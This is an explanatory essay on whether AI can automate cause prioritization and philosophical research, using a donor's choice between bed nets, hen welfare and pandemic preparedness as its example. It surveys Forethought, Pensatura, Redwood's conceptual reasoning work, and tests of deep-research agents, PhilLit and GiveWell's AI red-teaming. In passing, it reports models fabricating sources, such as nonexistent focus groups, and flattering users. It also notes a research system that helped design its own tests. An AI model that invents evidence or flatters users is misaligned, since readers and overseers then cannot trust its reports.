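# Can AI Automate Cause Prioritization and Philosophical Research?

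## What is cause prioritization research, and why ask whether AI can do it?

Cause prioritization research compares problems, or ways of working on them, by how much good extra resources would do. A researcher might ask whether a donor's million dollars would help most if spent on mosquito nets, campaigns against cages for laying hens, or preparation for the next pandemic. Much of this research comes out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

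Global priorities research is the academic form of cause prioritization and draws mainly on philosophy and economics. Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective donating, divides the questions roughly between the two disciplines in its introduction, *Global priorities research*. It assigns philosophers the question of how much animal welfare should count, and economists the question of whether economic growth makes human extinction less likely. A related term, macrostrategy, refers to research on how large present choices affect the long-run future, which is now mostly about the transition to advanced AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *Macrostrategy research* that this work has no settled name and overlaps heavily with global priorities research.

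### One comparison, five tasks

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, launched a fund that splits donations between global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, using a model that compares all three on one scale. *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports a first payout of more than $700,000. A project like this, like a donor with a million dollars to give, has to do five things: review evidence, build models, make forecasts, analyse concepts and reach a final value judgement.

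Reviewing evidence means finding out what people already know. For nets, there are randomised trials and years of delivery records, which can support an estimate like Rethink Priorities' $3,000 to $5,000 per life saved for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes nets. At $4,000 a life, the million dollars saves 250 people. There is less evidence on hen campaigns, mostly company pledges and any records of which companies kept them. There is even less on pandemic preparedness, because when it succeeds, nothing visible happens. Rethink Priorities asks funds for their data where it can and otherwise uses existing research and expert opinion. Some funds also estimate their own impact more cautiously than others. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the team adjusts the figures so that cautious funds are not penalised, which takes subjective judgement.

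Modelling uses the evidence to estimate what the next dollar buys. The estimate is first made in whatever unit suits the work, such as years of human life gained or years of chicken suffering averted, and it has to fall as a fund takes in more money and uses up its best opportunities. In the donor's case, suppose that each life saved means 60 more years of life, so the nets yield 15,000 years. Suppose too that the hen campaign would avert a million hen-years of suffering for the same money (an invented figure, chosen to keep the sums easy). The pandemic grant has no such total because it buys a change in a probability.

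That probability has to come from forecasting. To save 250 lives in expectation, the grant must lower the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by one in 400,000. Nobody could detect an effect that small in the record of past grants, so somebody has to judge how likely such a pandemic is and how much the money would change the odds. Rethink Priorities faces the same difficulty when it divides the total risk of human extinction between AI, biological and nuclear causes, and it warns that small changes in the shares can move significant portions of the budget. Forecasts about AI also affect the scores of the other options. In the model as Rethink Priorities described it at launch, anyone who puts the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe at 10% lowers the score of every fund that does not work on AI risk, including nets, by 10%.

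In conceptual analysis, researchers work out what the numbers mean and how to combine them. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that hens feel anything, and that if they do, a year of a hen's suffering matters 0.03 times as much as a year of human life. The expected weight is then 0.015, so the million hen-years count the same as the 15,000 human years. But the nets will almost certainly help somebody, while the campaign has an even chance of helping nobody, so a donor who dislikes that kind of gamble has a reason to buy nets. Rethink Priorities keeps the probability that an animal matters separate from the weight it gets if it does, so that cautious donors can treat the two differently. No trial can settle whether donors should be cautious in this way. Philosophers also disagree about how to combine the recommendations of rival moral theories. The model uses six methods and takes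 a weighted average of the results. One of them, Nash bargaining, treats the theories as parties negotiating over a shared budget.

Somebody then has to make the value judgement, which includes choosing the weight of 0.03 for hens and deciding how much a benefit in the next century counts against one today. With a weight of 0.3, helping hens would come out ahead by a factor of ten. Rethink Priorities offers donors a short quiz that computes a split from their answers, which makes the dependence on values easy to see, but donors still have to choose the values. The border between value judgement and conceptual analysis is blurry, because a good argument might change a donor's weight for hens, and a philosopher who believes that ethics has correct answers would regard the weight as something to discover.

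### How few people do this

Giving What We Can estimated that probably fewer than 300 people worked directly on global priorities research, and that all the centres together had $6–12 million a year. For comparison, an average British secondary school runs on about $6 million a year. The estimate is some years old, and its author thought it was probably too low, because many researchers who work within a single cause also produce work relevant to setting priorities.

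The academic side has since shrunk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024 after the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts, as 404 Media reported in *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024). Oxford's Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

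80,000 Hours guesses that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy work related to AI. Its clearest example of an organisation in the area is Forethought, a non-profit research group. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) budgets $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff in 2026, or $5.1 million for 16.02 if donors fund expansion. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of all prioritization effort within effective altruism in 2025 went into comparing specific interventions across causes, the kind of comparison the donor above needs. The other 98% went into ranking broad causes or ranking options within one cause.

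Money is only part of the reason. In *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a former organiser of London's effective altruism community complained that the movement had made minimal progress in nearly a decade on the question it started from. The work requires a combination of ethics, economics, history and international relations, and people who can do all of this are hard to find. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, twice missed its own targets for widening its research and said this was mainly because it had too few suitable staff. According to the same essay, a new research group also has to persuade someone with money or influence to act on its findings, and extra labour would not remove that obstacle.

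Still, software that can read, calculate and argue is of obvious interest to a field with so few people. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros compare the possible effect of AI tools on philosophy to that of the invention of writing. They mean tools that human philosophers would use to find relevant literature, catch errors in reasoning and work out which positions conflict. They set aside the idea of a machine that does philosophy itself.

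### Spend now or invest for later

Altruists disagree about whether to spend on urgent opportunities now or invest the money for later altruists to spend. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history*, sets out the case for patience. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, and if the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than the fund, the fund's share of that economy still rises sevenfold. Later altruists may also choose better. If the present owner of some money has a 60% chance of picking the right use for it and a successor would have an 80% chance, it is worth giving up as much as a fifth of the money's potential value to pass it on. The opposing view is that the present offers chances to do good that will not come again. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and two arguments are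 often given for this claim. The first is that humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before acquiring the wisdom or the settlements on other planets that would make it safe. The second is that some coming technology, most likely AI that surpasses human ability, will let whoever controls it fix their values in place permanently. If either argument is right, savings could arrive too late to make a difference.

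MacAskill doubts that people alive now are among the most influential ever. He measures a time's influence by the expected good that a unit of resources does when spent directly at that time. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the starting probability of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by about ten million to one. The existing arguments are informal and far weaker than that. History also gives reason for doubt. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, would have done better to leave money to the present than to try to improve the long-run future. MacAskill considers a good objection to the first argument. Nobody can send money a million years ahead, so a donor only needs to know whether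 now is more influential than the period in which the savings could still be used, which is much easier to believe. He grants that this is more plausible, but still thinks it unlikely that the present is more influential than every other time in the next thousand years. The answer depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives and how much of the future it determines, because someone who expects it to shape the future within a decade or two has little reason to invest for returns over two centuries.

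Research is one way to invest. Finding out whether hens suffer, or what makes pandemics likely, costs money now and improves later decisions, including those of people who didn't pay for it. With MacAskill's numbers, research that raised the chance of choosing well from 60% to 80% would do as much good for a $200 million budget as spending another $40 million on the right thing.

But later altruists with better tools may be able to reproduce findings cheaply, which isn't true of savings. Suppose a study costs $1 million today and an AI system could match it in 2032 for $1,000. An altruist who inherits the study in 2032 saves only the $1,000 it would cost to replace. Nearly all the rest of the study's value has to come from what people do differently before then. If they make few important decisions in those years, leaving the question to later researchers looks better than spending the million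 on it now.

80,000 Hours gives two answers to this challenge. The first is that AI abilities develop unevenly, so it would be unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon. This is a prediction about AI, and evidence on how well current systems do each of the five tasks can support or weaken it. The second is that nobody knows which risks will turn out to be urgent, so some people should be looking ahead already. This holds only to the extent that urgent decisions come before good AI tools do.

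### Tasks with and without an answer key

A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as web search or a code editor. A scaffold is the software around a language model that directs its searches, steps and use of tools.

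How far people can trust an AI system with research depends a good deal on whether they can check the result. A task is verifiable if people can check its result easily and reliably, as with a formal proof or a program with tests. A conceptual question has no accessible answer key and no agreed method, though people can still make progress on it by argument.

Some of the five tasks combine work that is easy to check with work that is hard to check. Anyone can check whether a trial of mosquito nets exists and whether a spreadsheet adds up, but it is harder to check whether the reviewer weighed a weak trial correctly or the modeller left out something important. A forecast of how many companies will drop caged eggs by next December can be checked then, but a forecast of pandemic deaths by 2100 can't be checked in time to help the donor. Whether the donor should mind an even chance of helping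 nobody is a conceptual question, which would stay open even if the forecasts and the spreadsheet were perfect.

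## Who proposes to automate this research, and what would they build?

### The 2024 essay competition

In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. The organiser, Owen Cotton-Barratt, argued in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* that advanced AI will put people in high-stakes situations where experience is a poor guide. He argued that how well they choose will depend on the quality of the thinking available to them, and that at some point this will probably depend on how good automated thinking is. He worried that AI might learn to act cleverly before it learned to act wisely.

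He used "wisdom" to mean thinking that avoids large-scale errors. A plan can be clever and still unwise if each step follows sensibly from the last but the whole sequence works against the original goal. He used "philosophy" to mean looking for answers by thinking when they can't be observed, which includes most conceptual questions. People might make a philosophical error about whether AI systems are conscious and so treat them badly. Very powerful AI systems might also make philosophical errors, for example about acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do.

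The competition drew 90 entries, and only one was obviously written by a language model alone, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Rudolf Laine won $7,000 for essays arguing that much of wisdom comes from applying lessons already learned, as cultures do with inherited customs, and less from working out solutions on the spot. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for proposing formal definitions of philosophy and wisdom, on the theory that nobody can automate either without them. Chris Leong won $4,000, partly for comparing ways to train wise AI advisers, such as having a model imitate people considered wise. Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for a short, practical proposal to build datasets for skills like spotting errors and misleading statements.

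$13,000 of the $20,000 in top prizes went to theories of what wisdom and philosophy are. Reading the entries made one judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, more confident that big theoretical insights about automating philosophy are extremely hard to find, and more optimistic about narrower work.

Several of the ten runners-up, who got $500 each, described tools that someone could start building. Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a map of philosophy. An AI system would read the papers in a large database and place each one by what it contributes and whom it cites, so that readers could see which objections nobody has answered. Maximilian Noichl had already built a pilot version covering some of the literature on the philosophy of AI. Paal Kvarberg had prototypes of a tool that represents a person's beliefs as a network of probabilities and shows how well the evidence supports the key premises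 of an argument. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley proposed systems to advise governments. These would begin by summarising what human experts think and might eventually do most of the expert discussion themselves.

Another judge, the philosopher David Manley, pointed out that a map of the literature can improve human thinking without being wise itself. Building a system that reaches philosophical conclusions for people is a different project. Manley finished the judging more optimistic that such a system can be built, but hesitant about whether people should want it. He thought users would need to inspect its whole chain of reasoning. One of the winning essays, by Oscar Delaney, argued against making AI "wise" at all, because people have to take wise intuitions on faith.

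### Why speed up tools that are coming anyway?

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list several kinds of AI tools, including ones for forecasting, fact-checking, philosophy, negotiation and specific dangers such as pandemics. They accept that companies will presumably build these tools eventually if they are useful, and they doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. They think a speedup of a few weeks or months is realistic for commercially attractive tools, and many months or even years for others.

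Getting a useful tool a few months sooner could matter if it then arrives before the danger it addresses. If a dangerous capability appears in June and a tool for handling it is due in August, bringing the tool forward by three months puts it ahead of the danger. The same three months would achieve much less if the tool was due two years after the capability. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that one group can speed up a useful tool by itself, whereas delaying a harmful one may take wide agreement.

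They suggest four ways to do it:

- collect examples of good work and build tests that score performance, since developers can train against both;
- build scaffolds that get more out of existing models;
- persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on the tools;
- remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface or an institution that isn't ready to use the tool.

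They therefore recommended that around 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such tools immediately, and expected that more than half might reasonably do so later.

There are good reasons to doubt that such efforts would last. Extra investment may only displace work that companies would have done, and automation may soon make the same work trivially easy to repeat, as when deep learning made earlier generations of translation software obsolete. In response, Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends choosing tools that the market neglects, and favoring good datasets, which stay useful when models change, over scaffolds built around one model. Even a temporary lead is worth having if it comes at a critical time, so the case for these efforts depends on knowing roughly when that time will be.

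Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also accept the case for postponing some research until AI can do it cheaply, so that people can do other work in the meantime.

### Forecasts, scenarios and public information

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools in more detail. The one closest to existing technology is a forecasting service that works like a search engine. A user types a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several questions with definite answers, perhaps checking with the user which of them matter. A model trained for forecasting then looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for other relevant information and gives a probability for each question. The user gets a summary and an explanation of how the precise questions differ from the vague one.

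The user gives the scenario planner a description of a situation and an action they are considering. Language models play the main actors, as in a role-playing game, and a "game master" system determines what follows from their choices. After hundreds of runs, the planner reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments decided it. The user can then ask what would have happened under a different plan.

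The last tool is for understanding current events. It takes a news story, compares it with a database of facts and inferences about the people and organisations involved, and returns about a page of likely motives and other points worth knowing. Analysts call this open-source intelligence, because it relies mainly on public information.

A donor choosing between bed nets, hen welfare and pandemic preparedness could use the forecaster to estimate the chance of a pandemic, the planner to work out what a preparedness grant might change, and the news tool to spot signs that food companies are backing out of cage-free pledges.

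Forethought thinks developers could already build basic versions of these tools. The forecaster should be the easiest to improve, because developers can score its forecasts once the questions resolve. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a biased game master would distort every run, so a thousand scenarios could all be wrong in the same direction. The news tool could easily generate plausible explanations for why a minister or a company did something, but identifying the right one is much harder and sometimes impossible from public information.

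These tools could need a lot of computing power and user time, so Forethought expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations. Someone inside each organisation would have to stake their reputation on the tool before others there adopted it. If better forecasts mostly come from spending more on computing, the richest users will have the best forecasts and could use them against everyone else. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting. Its sketches are meant to inspire people to build the tools, and it suggests modest first steps, such as a simple forecasting prototype, a war-game simulator or a browser extension that explains claims in the news.

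### A hundred times more macrostrategy

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have a more ambitious plan. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from March 2026, lists their ideas roughly in order of how excited they are about each. Automated macrostrategy comes second, after an organisation to evaluate the character of AI models. They want AI that can design rights and institutions for digital beings, identify the risks new technologies will bring, and produce new ideas comparable to acausal trade. They think having it even three to six months earlier "could be a huge deal", and that a deliberate effort might speed it up by that much.

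The effort would need examples of good strategic reasoning to train on, tests to measure progress, and scaffolds to help models do the work. AI researchers would also need a way to build on each other's findings, which MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine as an improvement on journals and peer review. Human managers would have to learn in advance how to get the most from the latest models. Somebody would also have to be willing to spend much more than $100 million on inference (running trained models), which is at least 24 times Forethought's planned budget for 2026.

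One of the first jobs would be to plan how to raise the output of macrostrategy research a hundredfold. If only dozens of people do this work now, as 80,000 Hours guesses, that would match the output of several thousand people. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to reserve computing power in advance, secure priority access to new models, and get soft commitments from decision-makers to draw on the results, since the extra research does no good if nobody acts on it.

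They expect models to remain weaker at philosophy and strategy than at other skills unless somebody intervenes. Correct answers are hard to produce in these fields, there are few great examples to learn from, and few human graders can tell strong work from weak. They want more datasets like the one of expert-rated arguments by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, though they estimate that training would take dozens of times more human ratings. They do not show how they got three to six months. At the time of the list, Forethought was working on AI character and space governance, and described itself only as very interested in automating macrostrategy.

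### Philosophy on demand

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have started building a machine that does philosophy itself, an idea they had earlier set aside. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) writes that they had thought such machines were further off but now have a working prototype called Pensatura.

Pensatura divides the work on a philosophical question among AI tasks that research sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an overall answer. It records each argument's premises and, separately, a claim about how far they support the conclusion, so a later inquiry can challenge that claim without disputing the premises. The system also keeps rival interpretations of a text side by side and marks where it has improved an argument beyond what the author wrote. For arguments in formal logic, it uses Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

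Pensatura is intended for people who have a decision to make. Clay gives the example of an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests used to assess it. Passing those tests is weaker evidence than it looks. How much weaker it is, and how much authority it still justifies, are partly philosophical questions. For now, Pensatura covers only questions about AI research, but its developers hope to extend it to policymaking and medicine.

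The project already uses about 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, equivalent to roughly 15,000 books of 100,000 words each. Clay expects it to use hundreds of billions a day by the end of March 2027. Token counts don't measure quality, and he is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success. The post appeared on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The site's editor, Justin Weinberg, called the project an interesting experiment but doubted that philosophy is mainly about getting answers, and worried about what such technology might replace.

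Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects the same sort of spending across the discipline. A question in metaphysics often depends on claims in semantics, epistemology or physics, and AI systems can follow such connections through far more material than a person can. They could also formalize published theories and search for counterexamples. Because there is always another counterexample to look for, more money would buy better results, and philosophy would become a subject that needs capital. He thinks this will work best in formal areas such as decision theory, which is somewhat relevant to how donors should handle gambles like the hen campaign. But in October 2026 he knew of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

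### AI intellectuals

Ozzie Gooen, who makes software for decision analysis, would like AI to serve as a trusted expert. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) uses "AI intellectuals" to mean software that does high-level strategic analysis as well as human intellectuals do and earns similar trust. His sample questions include which public companies should fire their chief executives and "how should resources be allocated across different domains to maximize positive impact". The second question is cause prioritization.

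He thinks existing AI technology is enough to build one. The writers and forecasters his community trusts most rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, and he sees no reason why software couldn't do the same. He answers the objection that AI only gets good at tasks people can check by arguing that it has also improved at writing simple, maintainable code, which is hard to score. He suggests testing strategic ability through forecasting, through strategy games such as Civilization 5, and by asking a system to predict what a particular expert would conclude after thinking a question over. The last test rewards agreement with the expert even where the expert is wrong. His most concrete evidence is his own experience with Squiggle AI, a tool that uses language models to automate decision analysis. He found that some basic prompting and software around the models made the results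 much better.

Gooen expects the effects to be modest. He imagines a company whose overall strategy improves by 20% but whose profits rise by only 0.5%, because most of its success depends on other things. Bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, and someone had usually recommended the right course already. Good forecasting methods have existed for years, but few people use them. He expects the first systems to be mediocre but useful, trust to grow slowly, and effective altruists to be among the early users.

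He uses this slow uptake to explain why companies neglect the area and to argue that it is fairly safe. An AI adviser twice as good as the best human ones would change things gradually and could help people decide whether to build a better one. But slow uptake also weakens the case for getting the tools a few months sooner, because if institutions take years to trust a new adviser, a three-month head start may be lost before anyone important listens to it. Cause prioritization might be an exception, since the people who do it already take forecasts and explicit models seriously.

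### Improving conceptual reasoning on purpose

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has a more general argument for starting early. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, written with the AI company Anthropic, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) expect that once models can work on reducing AI risk at the level of human experts, AI-assisted output might far exceed what people produce unaided. Whether the work gets done in time would then depend largely on how early the automation starts relative to when dangerous capabilities arrive.

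If its premise holds, this argument is strong, as an example with invented figures shows. A hundred researchers working unaided for five years produce 500 person-years of research. If AI then multiplies their output by a hundred, they produce more than 800 person-years in a month. Getting that AI one month earlier would therefore add more research before a fixed deadline than the five years of unaided work did. But this counts only the quantity of research. A hundred times as many papers would not be worth a hundred times as much if nobody could tell the good ones from the bad, or if the field was short of something other than research hours.

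Redwood doesn't expect ordinary AI development to take care of this, because current training relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback, and conceptual questions offer little of either. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction within research on making AI systems pursue the right goals. He calls running experiments the most obvious fit for the abilities AI is gaining now, and treats automating conceptual work separately. Redwood and Anthropic built their index to measure conceptual reasoning so that developers can improve it.

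### Does this speed up dangerous AI too?

An AI system that reasons better about ethics may well reason better about everything else, including how to build more powerful AI. In his competition announcement, Cotton-Barratt asked whether automating wisdom and philosophy was just work on AI capabilities, and answered "Maybe!" He defended the work by arguing that some systems could be much wiser than others of equal general intelligence, so it is possible to work on wisdom in particular.

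The fuller reply in Forethought's appendices distinguishes between applications. Negotiation tools are peripheral to AI progress. They might speed it up by attracting investment to the industry and slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and the net effect is probably very small. Automating research in one field could help to automate it in others, and that effect might be substantial. People then have to weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if they didn't build it and advanced AI came later. Forethought considers any speed-up a drawback but expects going without such tools to become more harmful as AI takes over more of the work that matters.

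Negotiation is an easier case than philosophy and strategy, because reasoning about those is much closer to general intelligence, and so to what makes AI dangerous. One of the competition's runners-up proposed training models to draw conclusions from premises learned in different contexts, arguing that good philosophy requires this. The judge Linh Chi Nguyen guessed that success would be bad on balance, because the gain to philosophy would not justify the advance in dangerous abilities.

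In MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to an AI safety research fellowship, Oesterheld concedes that many of the skills that would help with this work, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, also create the risk. AI companies already have strong reasons to improve those skills, so he wants to work on abilities that ordinary training neglects or even damages, for example by teaching models to flatter their users. This answers the objection only if a model can get much better at judging arguments about ethics or strategy without getting much better at planning in general, and somebody would have to show that by experiment. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes work with the same rated arguments that make up most of the index, promises a longer explanation of why improving conceptual reasoning helps safety in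 particular.

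## Can AI review the evidence and build cost-effectiveness models?

### How an automated review works

A systematic review is an attempt to find and summarise every study that bears on a question, using a method others could repeat. Researchers search databases, throw out irrelevant results (screening), copy the facts they need from each remaining study into a table (extraction), write up what the studies show together (synthesis), and check that each claim matches its source. AI systems can now attempt all five steps. Mistakes in the search are the hardest to notice, because readers can't tell from the finished review which studies it missed.

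"Deep research" agents, a feature of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run most of this as a single loop. In the simple version that *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes, the agent can search the web, fetch a page or stop at each step. Each search returns titles, URLs and snippets, and the agent adds the pages it fetches to a pool of evidence. When it stops, it writes a report from the pool. A good report agrees with its sources, deals with conflicts between them and answers the whole question.

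A systematic search should find nearly all the relevant studies and be easy to repeat. According to Klerings in *Uses for large language models in systematic literature searching*, the evidence on whether language models help with this is mixed. An agent that chooses each query based on the last result may also search differently each time it runs.

Screening has gone better. *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews* (2025) tested models on more than 8,000 candidate papers that people had already sorted for a real review, and the system made fewer errors than a single human screener. But when Szmit and Lisiak-Felicka (2026) tried AI tools on a review of cybersecurity in local government, the quality of screening from abstracts alone was relatively low. An abstract may leave out the detail that decides whether a study belongs. *CARF* (2026) surveys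 research on screening and extraction and concludes that language models save reviewers a lot of work but still need human checking.

To extract data for a review, two researchers typically record 50 to 100 pieces of information per study, which can take up to three hours, according to IPN, a German institute for science and mathematics education. *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence* (Jansen, Liebenow et al., 2025) reports the largest test of AI on this task, in which eight models repeated published reviews covering 2,179 studies and more than 300,000 pieces of data. Accuracy ranged from excellent to inadequate, and was highest when the request was clear and the paper gave the answer unambiguously. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, Van Dijk et al., 2026) reports precision and recall above 0.8 on a digital health review, so more than four in five of the program's entries were right,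 and it found more than four in five of those it should have found. That is accurate enough for the first draft of a table, but not for a number that decides a grant. These tools are better suited to trials of mosquito nets, which usually report deaths in each group, than to food companies' pledges, which may omit the number of hens covered.

Synthesis can go wrong even if every source is real. *DeepFact* (2026) lists typical errors in deep-research reports, such as quoting studies with opposite results as if they agreed, or leaving out a condition that a finding depends on. Another is reporting a 50% improvement without mentioning that the starting rate was 0.2%, which would badly mislead a donor who wants to know how many people a programme helps.

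### How often the citations are wrong

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. The second failure is harder to catch. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the citations in reports by 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. Accuracy fell when the models searched more.

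*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) includes figures from two other tests. In a 2025 test on 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. In a 2026 test on 100 tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so the lower figures don't mean that the systems got worse. Even at 94%, a report with 100 citations would contain about six that don't support their claims, and the reader couldn't tell which ones without checking.

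Some systems have a main agent that directs several helpers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in finished reports to the agent that introduced them. In one system, the main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors. Most of the main agent's errors were in citations, but 31% were hallucinations, meaning that it made something up. Many errors enter after the helpers have finished their work, which may help explain why extra searching doesn't improve accuracy. Changes aimed at the weak points substantially improved the citations.

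Having a second AI check the first helps, but the checker can also make mistakes. *DeepFact* gives an example in which an AI checker marked a sentence as supported by its source, but a human reader judged that the source contradicted it.

### PhilLit, a review tool for philosophers

In February 2026, Himmelreich and Meyer introduced PhilLit, a free program, in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* on Daily Nous. It takes a topic and returns an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised by debates and positions, with an annotated bibliography. Although the program is free, it runs on Claude, and users who pay by the amount of text processed spend $9 to $13 per review on average.

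PhilLit avoids inventing references by searching only the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the PhilPapers index and five other academic sources. It then checks every title, author, year and page range against database records and deletes any detail it can't confirm. Its bibliographies may therefore be missing details such as volume numbers, but they shouldn't include works that don't exist. These checks don't cover what PhilLit says about a work, so it could still cite a real article for an argument that the article's author rejects.

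At the launch, Himmelreich and Meyer had not measured whether the reviews were accurate, comprehensive or perceptive, and they wrote that they didn't know how good the reviews were. They planned two studies in which philosophers would judge reviews on topics they already knew well. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who had proposed an AI-built map of philosophy, was among the first to try the program. His first run used a more expensive model and cost just over $20. Because of a set-up fault, the program ran without one of its search services and used other databases instead, which a reader of the finished review might not have noticed.

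Many of the philosophers who commented were less interested in accuracy than in whether anyone should want such a tool. Alexei Kazakov compared using one to a novelist having a machine read fiction for them, and thought reading should be one of the joys of the job. David Wallace replied that nobody would object to AI summaries in cancer research, because people want that research to produce cures, not better oncologists. On this view, philosophers who want to increase human understanding should judge the tool by its results, and those who do philosophy to become better people have reason to avoid it. Another commenter thought this was a false choice, because increasing understanding requires people who have practised thinking well. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* reports that a reader asked ChatGPT to predict the comments, and it predicted more discussion of PhilLit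 as a tool and less of the purpose of philosophy than there was.

Like the cancer patient, a donor who wants to know whether hens suffer can judge by results, so the practical objections matter more to them. One commenter worried that readers would treat the works PhilLit selects as the important ones and ignore everything else. Himmelreich answered that the program does nothing specific to counter bias, but that asking colleagues and following citations is probably more biased. Much of the literature on cause prioritization also consists of forum posts and reports on organisations' websites, so a search limited to academic databases would miss a good deal of it.

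### AI critics at GiveWell

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) describes an experiment, run from May to September 2025, in which GiveWell used AI to look for ways its own research could be wrong. For each of six areas of grantmaking, GiveWell had ChatGPT write a 15- to 20-page overview of the academic literature. It then gave the overview and its own research to a model and told it to come up with 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether each was already in GiveWell's report, estimate how much each mattered, and keep the best 15. Staff then reviewed the list. The whole process took about 75 minutes of human time per area.

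About 85% of the criticisms seemed unlikely to affect the conclusions or misunderstood the research. GiveWell found 17 worth pursuing across the six areas, but its staff had already thought of 11 and hadn't included them in the material they gave the AI. The other six were new to them. One was that better housing may explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credits to bed nets. Another was that malnourished children enter treatment when their weight is at its lowest, so some would have gained weight anyway and the programme looks more effective than it is.

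The supporting details were much less reliable. The models raised a reasonable worry that chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but they cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that don't appear to exist. They also gave figures, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without a sound basis. They did better on subjects GiveWell had studied less. For syphilis, the AI overview found studies GiveWell hadn't seen, though GiveWell's later review found others the AI had missed.

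By December 2025 GiveWell had the informal impression that about 30% of criticisms were useful, mainly because newer models made up less and understood its research better. *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* attributes the limitations to the original set-up, in which one model did everything in a single pass. Its author built a six-stage pipeline with several agents. A better pipeline may well help, but if GiveWell's impression is right, the models were at least part of the problem. Even if only 15% of criticisms are useful, getting two or three points worth investigating for 75 minutes of staff time is worthwhile in an area that would otherwise get no outside criticism. GiveWell didn't expect the criticisms to lead to major changes in its grants.

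### Scoring papers at The Unjournal

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that could inform important global decisions, and publishes their evaluations. To help choose which papers to evaluate, it has a prototype that collects new ones from sources such as the National Bureau of Economic Research and the Effective Altruism Forum (The Unjournal, 2026). AI models score each paper from 0 to 10 on relevance to decisions, timing, real-world influence, method and prominence. If the work is prominent, relevance counts for 40% of the total and method for 10%. Otherwise, they count for 30% and 25%. The Unjournal compared the scores with 353 decisions by its own staff and adjusted the scores by field.

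A high score means that a paper would be worth paying to evaluate, not that it is good. A famous but flawed paper can outscore a careful but obscure one, because more people may be relying on it. In The Unjournal's planned workflow, people will still rate and vote on the papers. Purely conceptual work scores very low on method, so the system would do little to find good macrostrategy essays.

The Unjournal has also tested whether AI can evaluate the papers themselves. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 Pro, then a leading OpenAI model, 45 economics and social science papers that paid experts had already rated. The model got the experts' scoring guide and a single prompt for each paper. The study measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was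 0.43 between two human experts and 0.44 between the model and a human expert, with the second figure corrected because the model was compared with an average of several experts.

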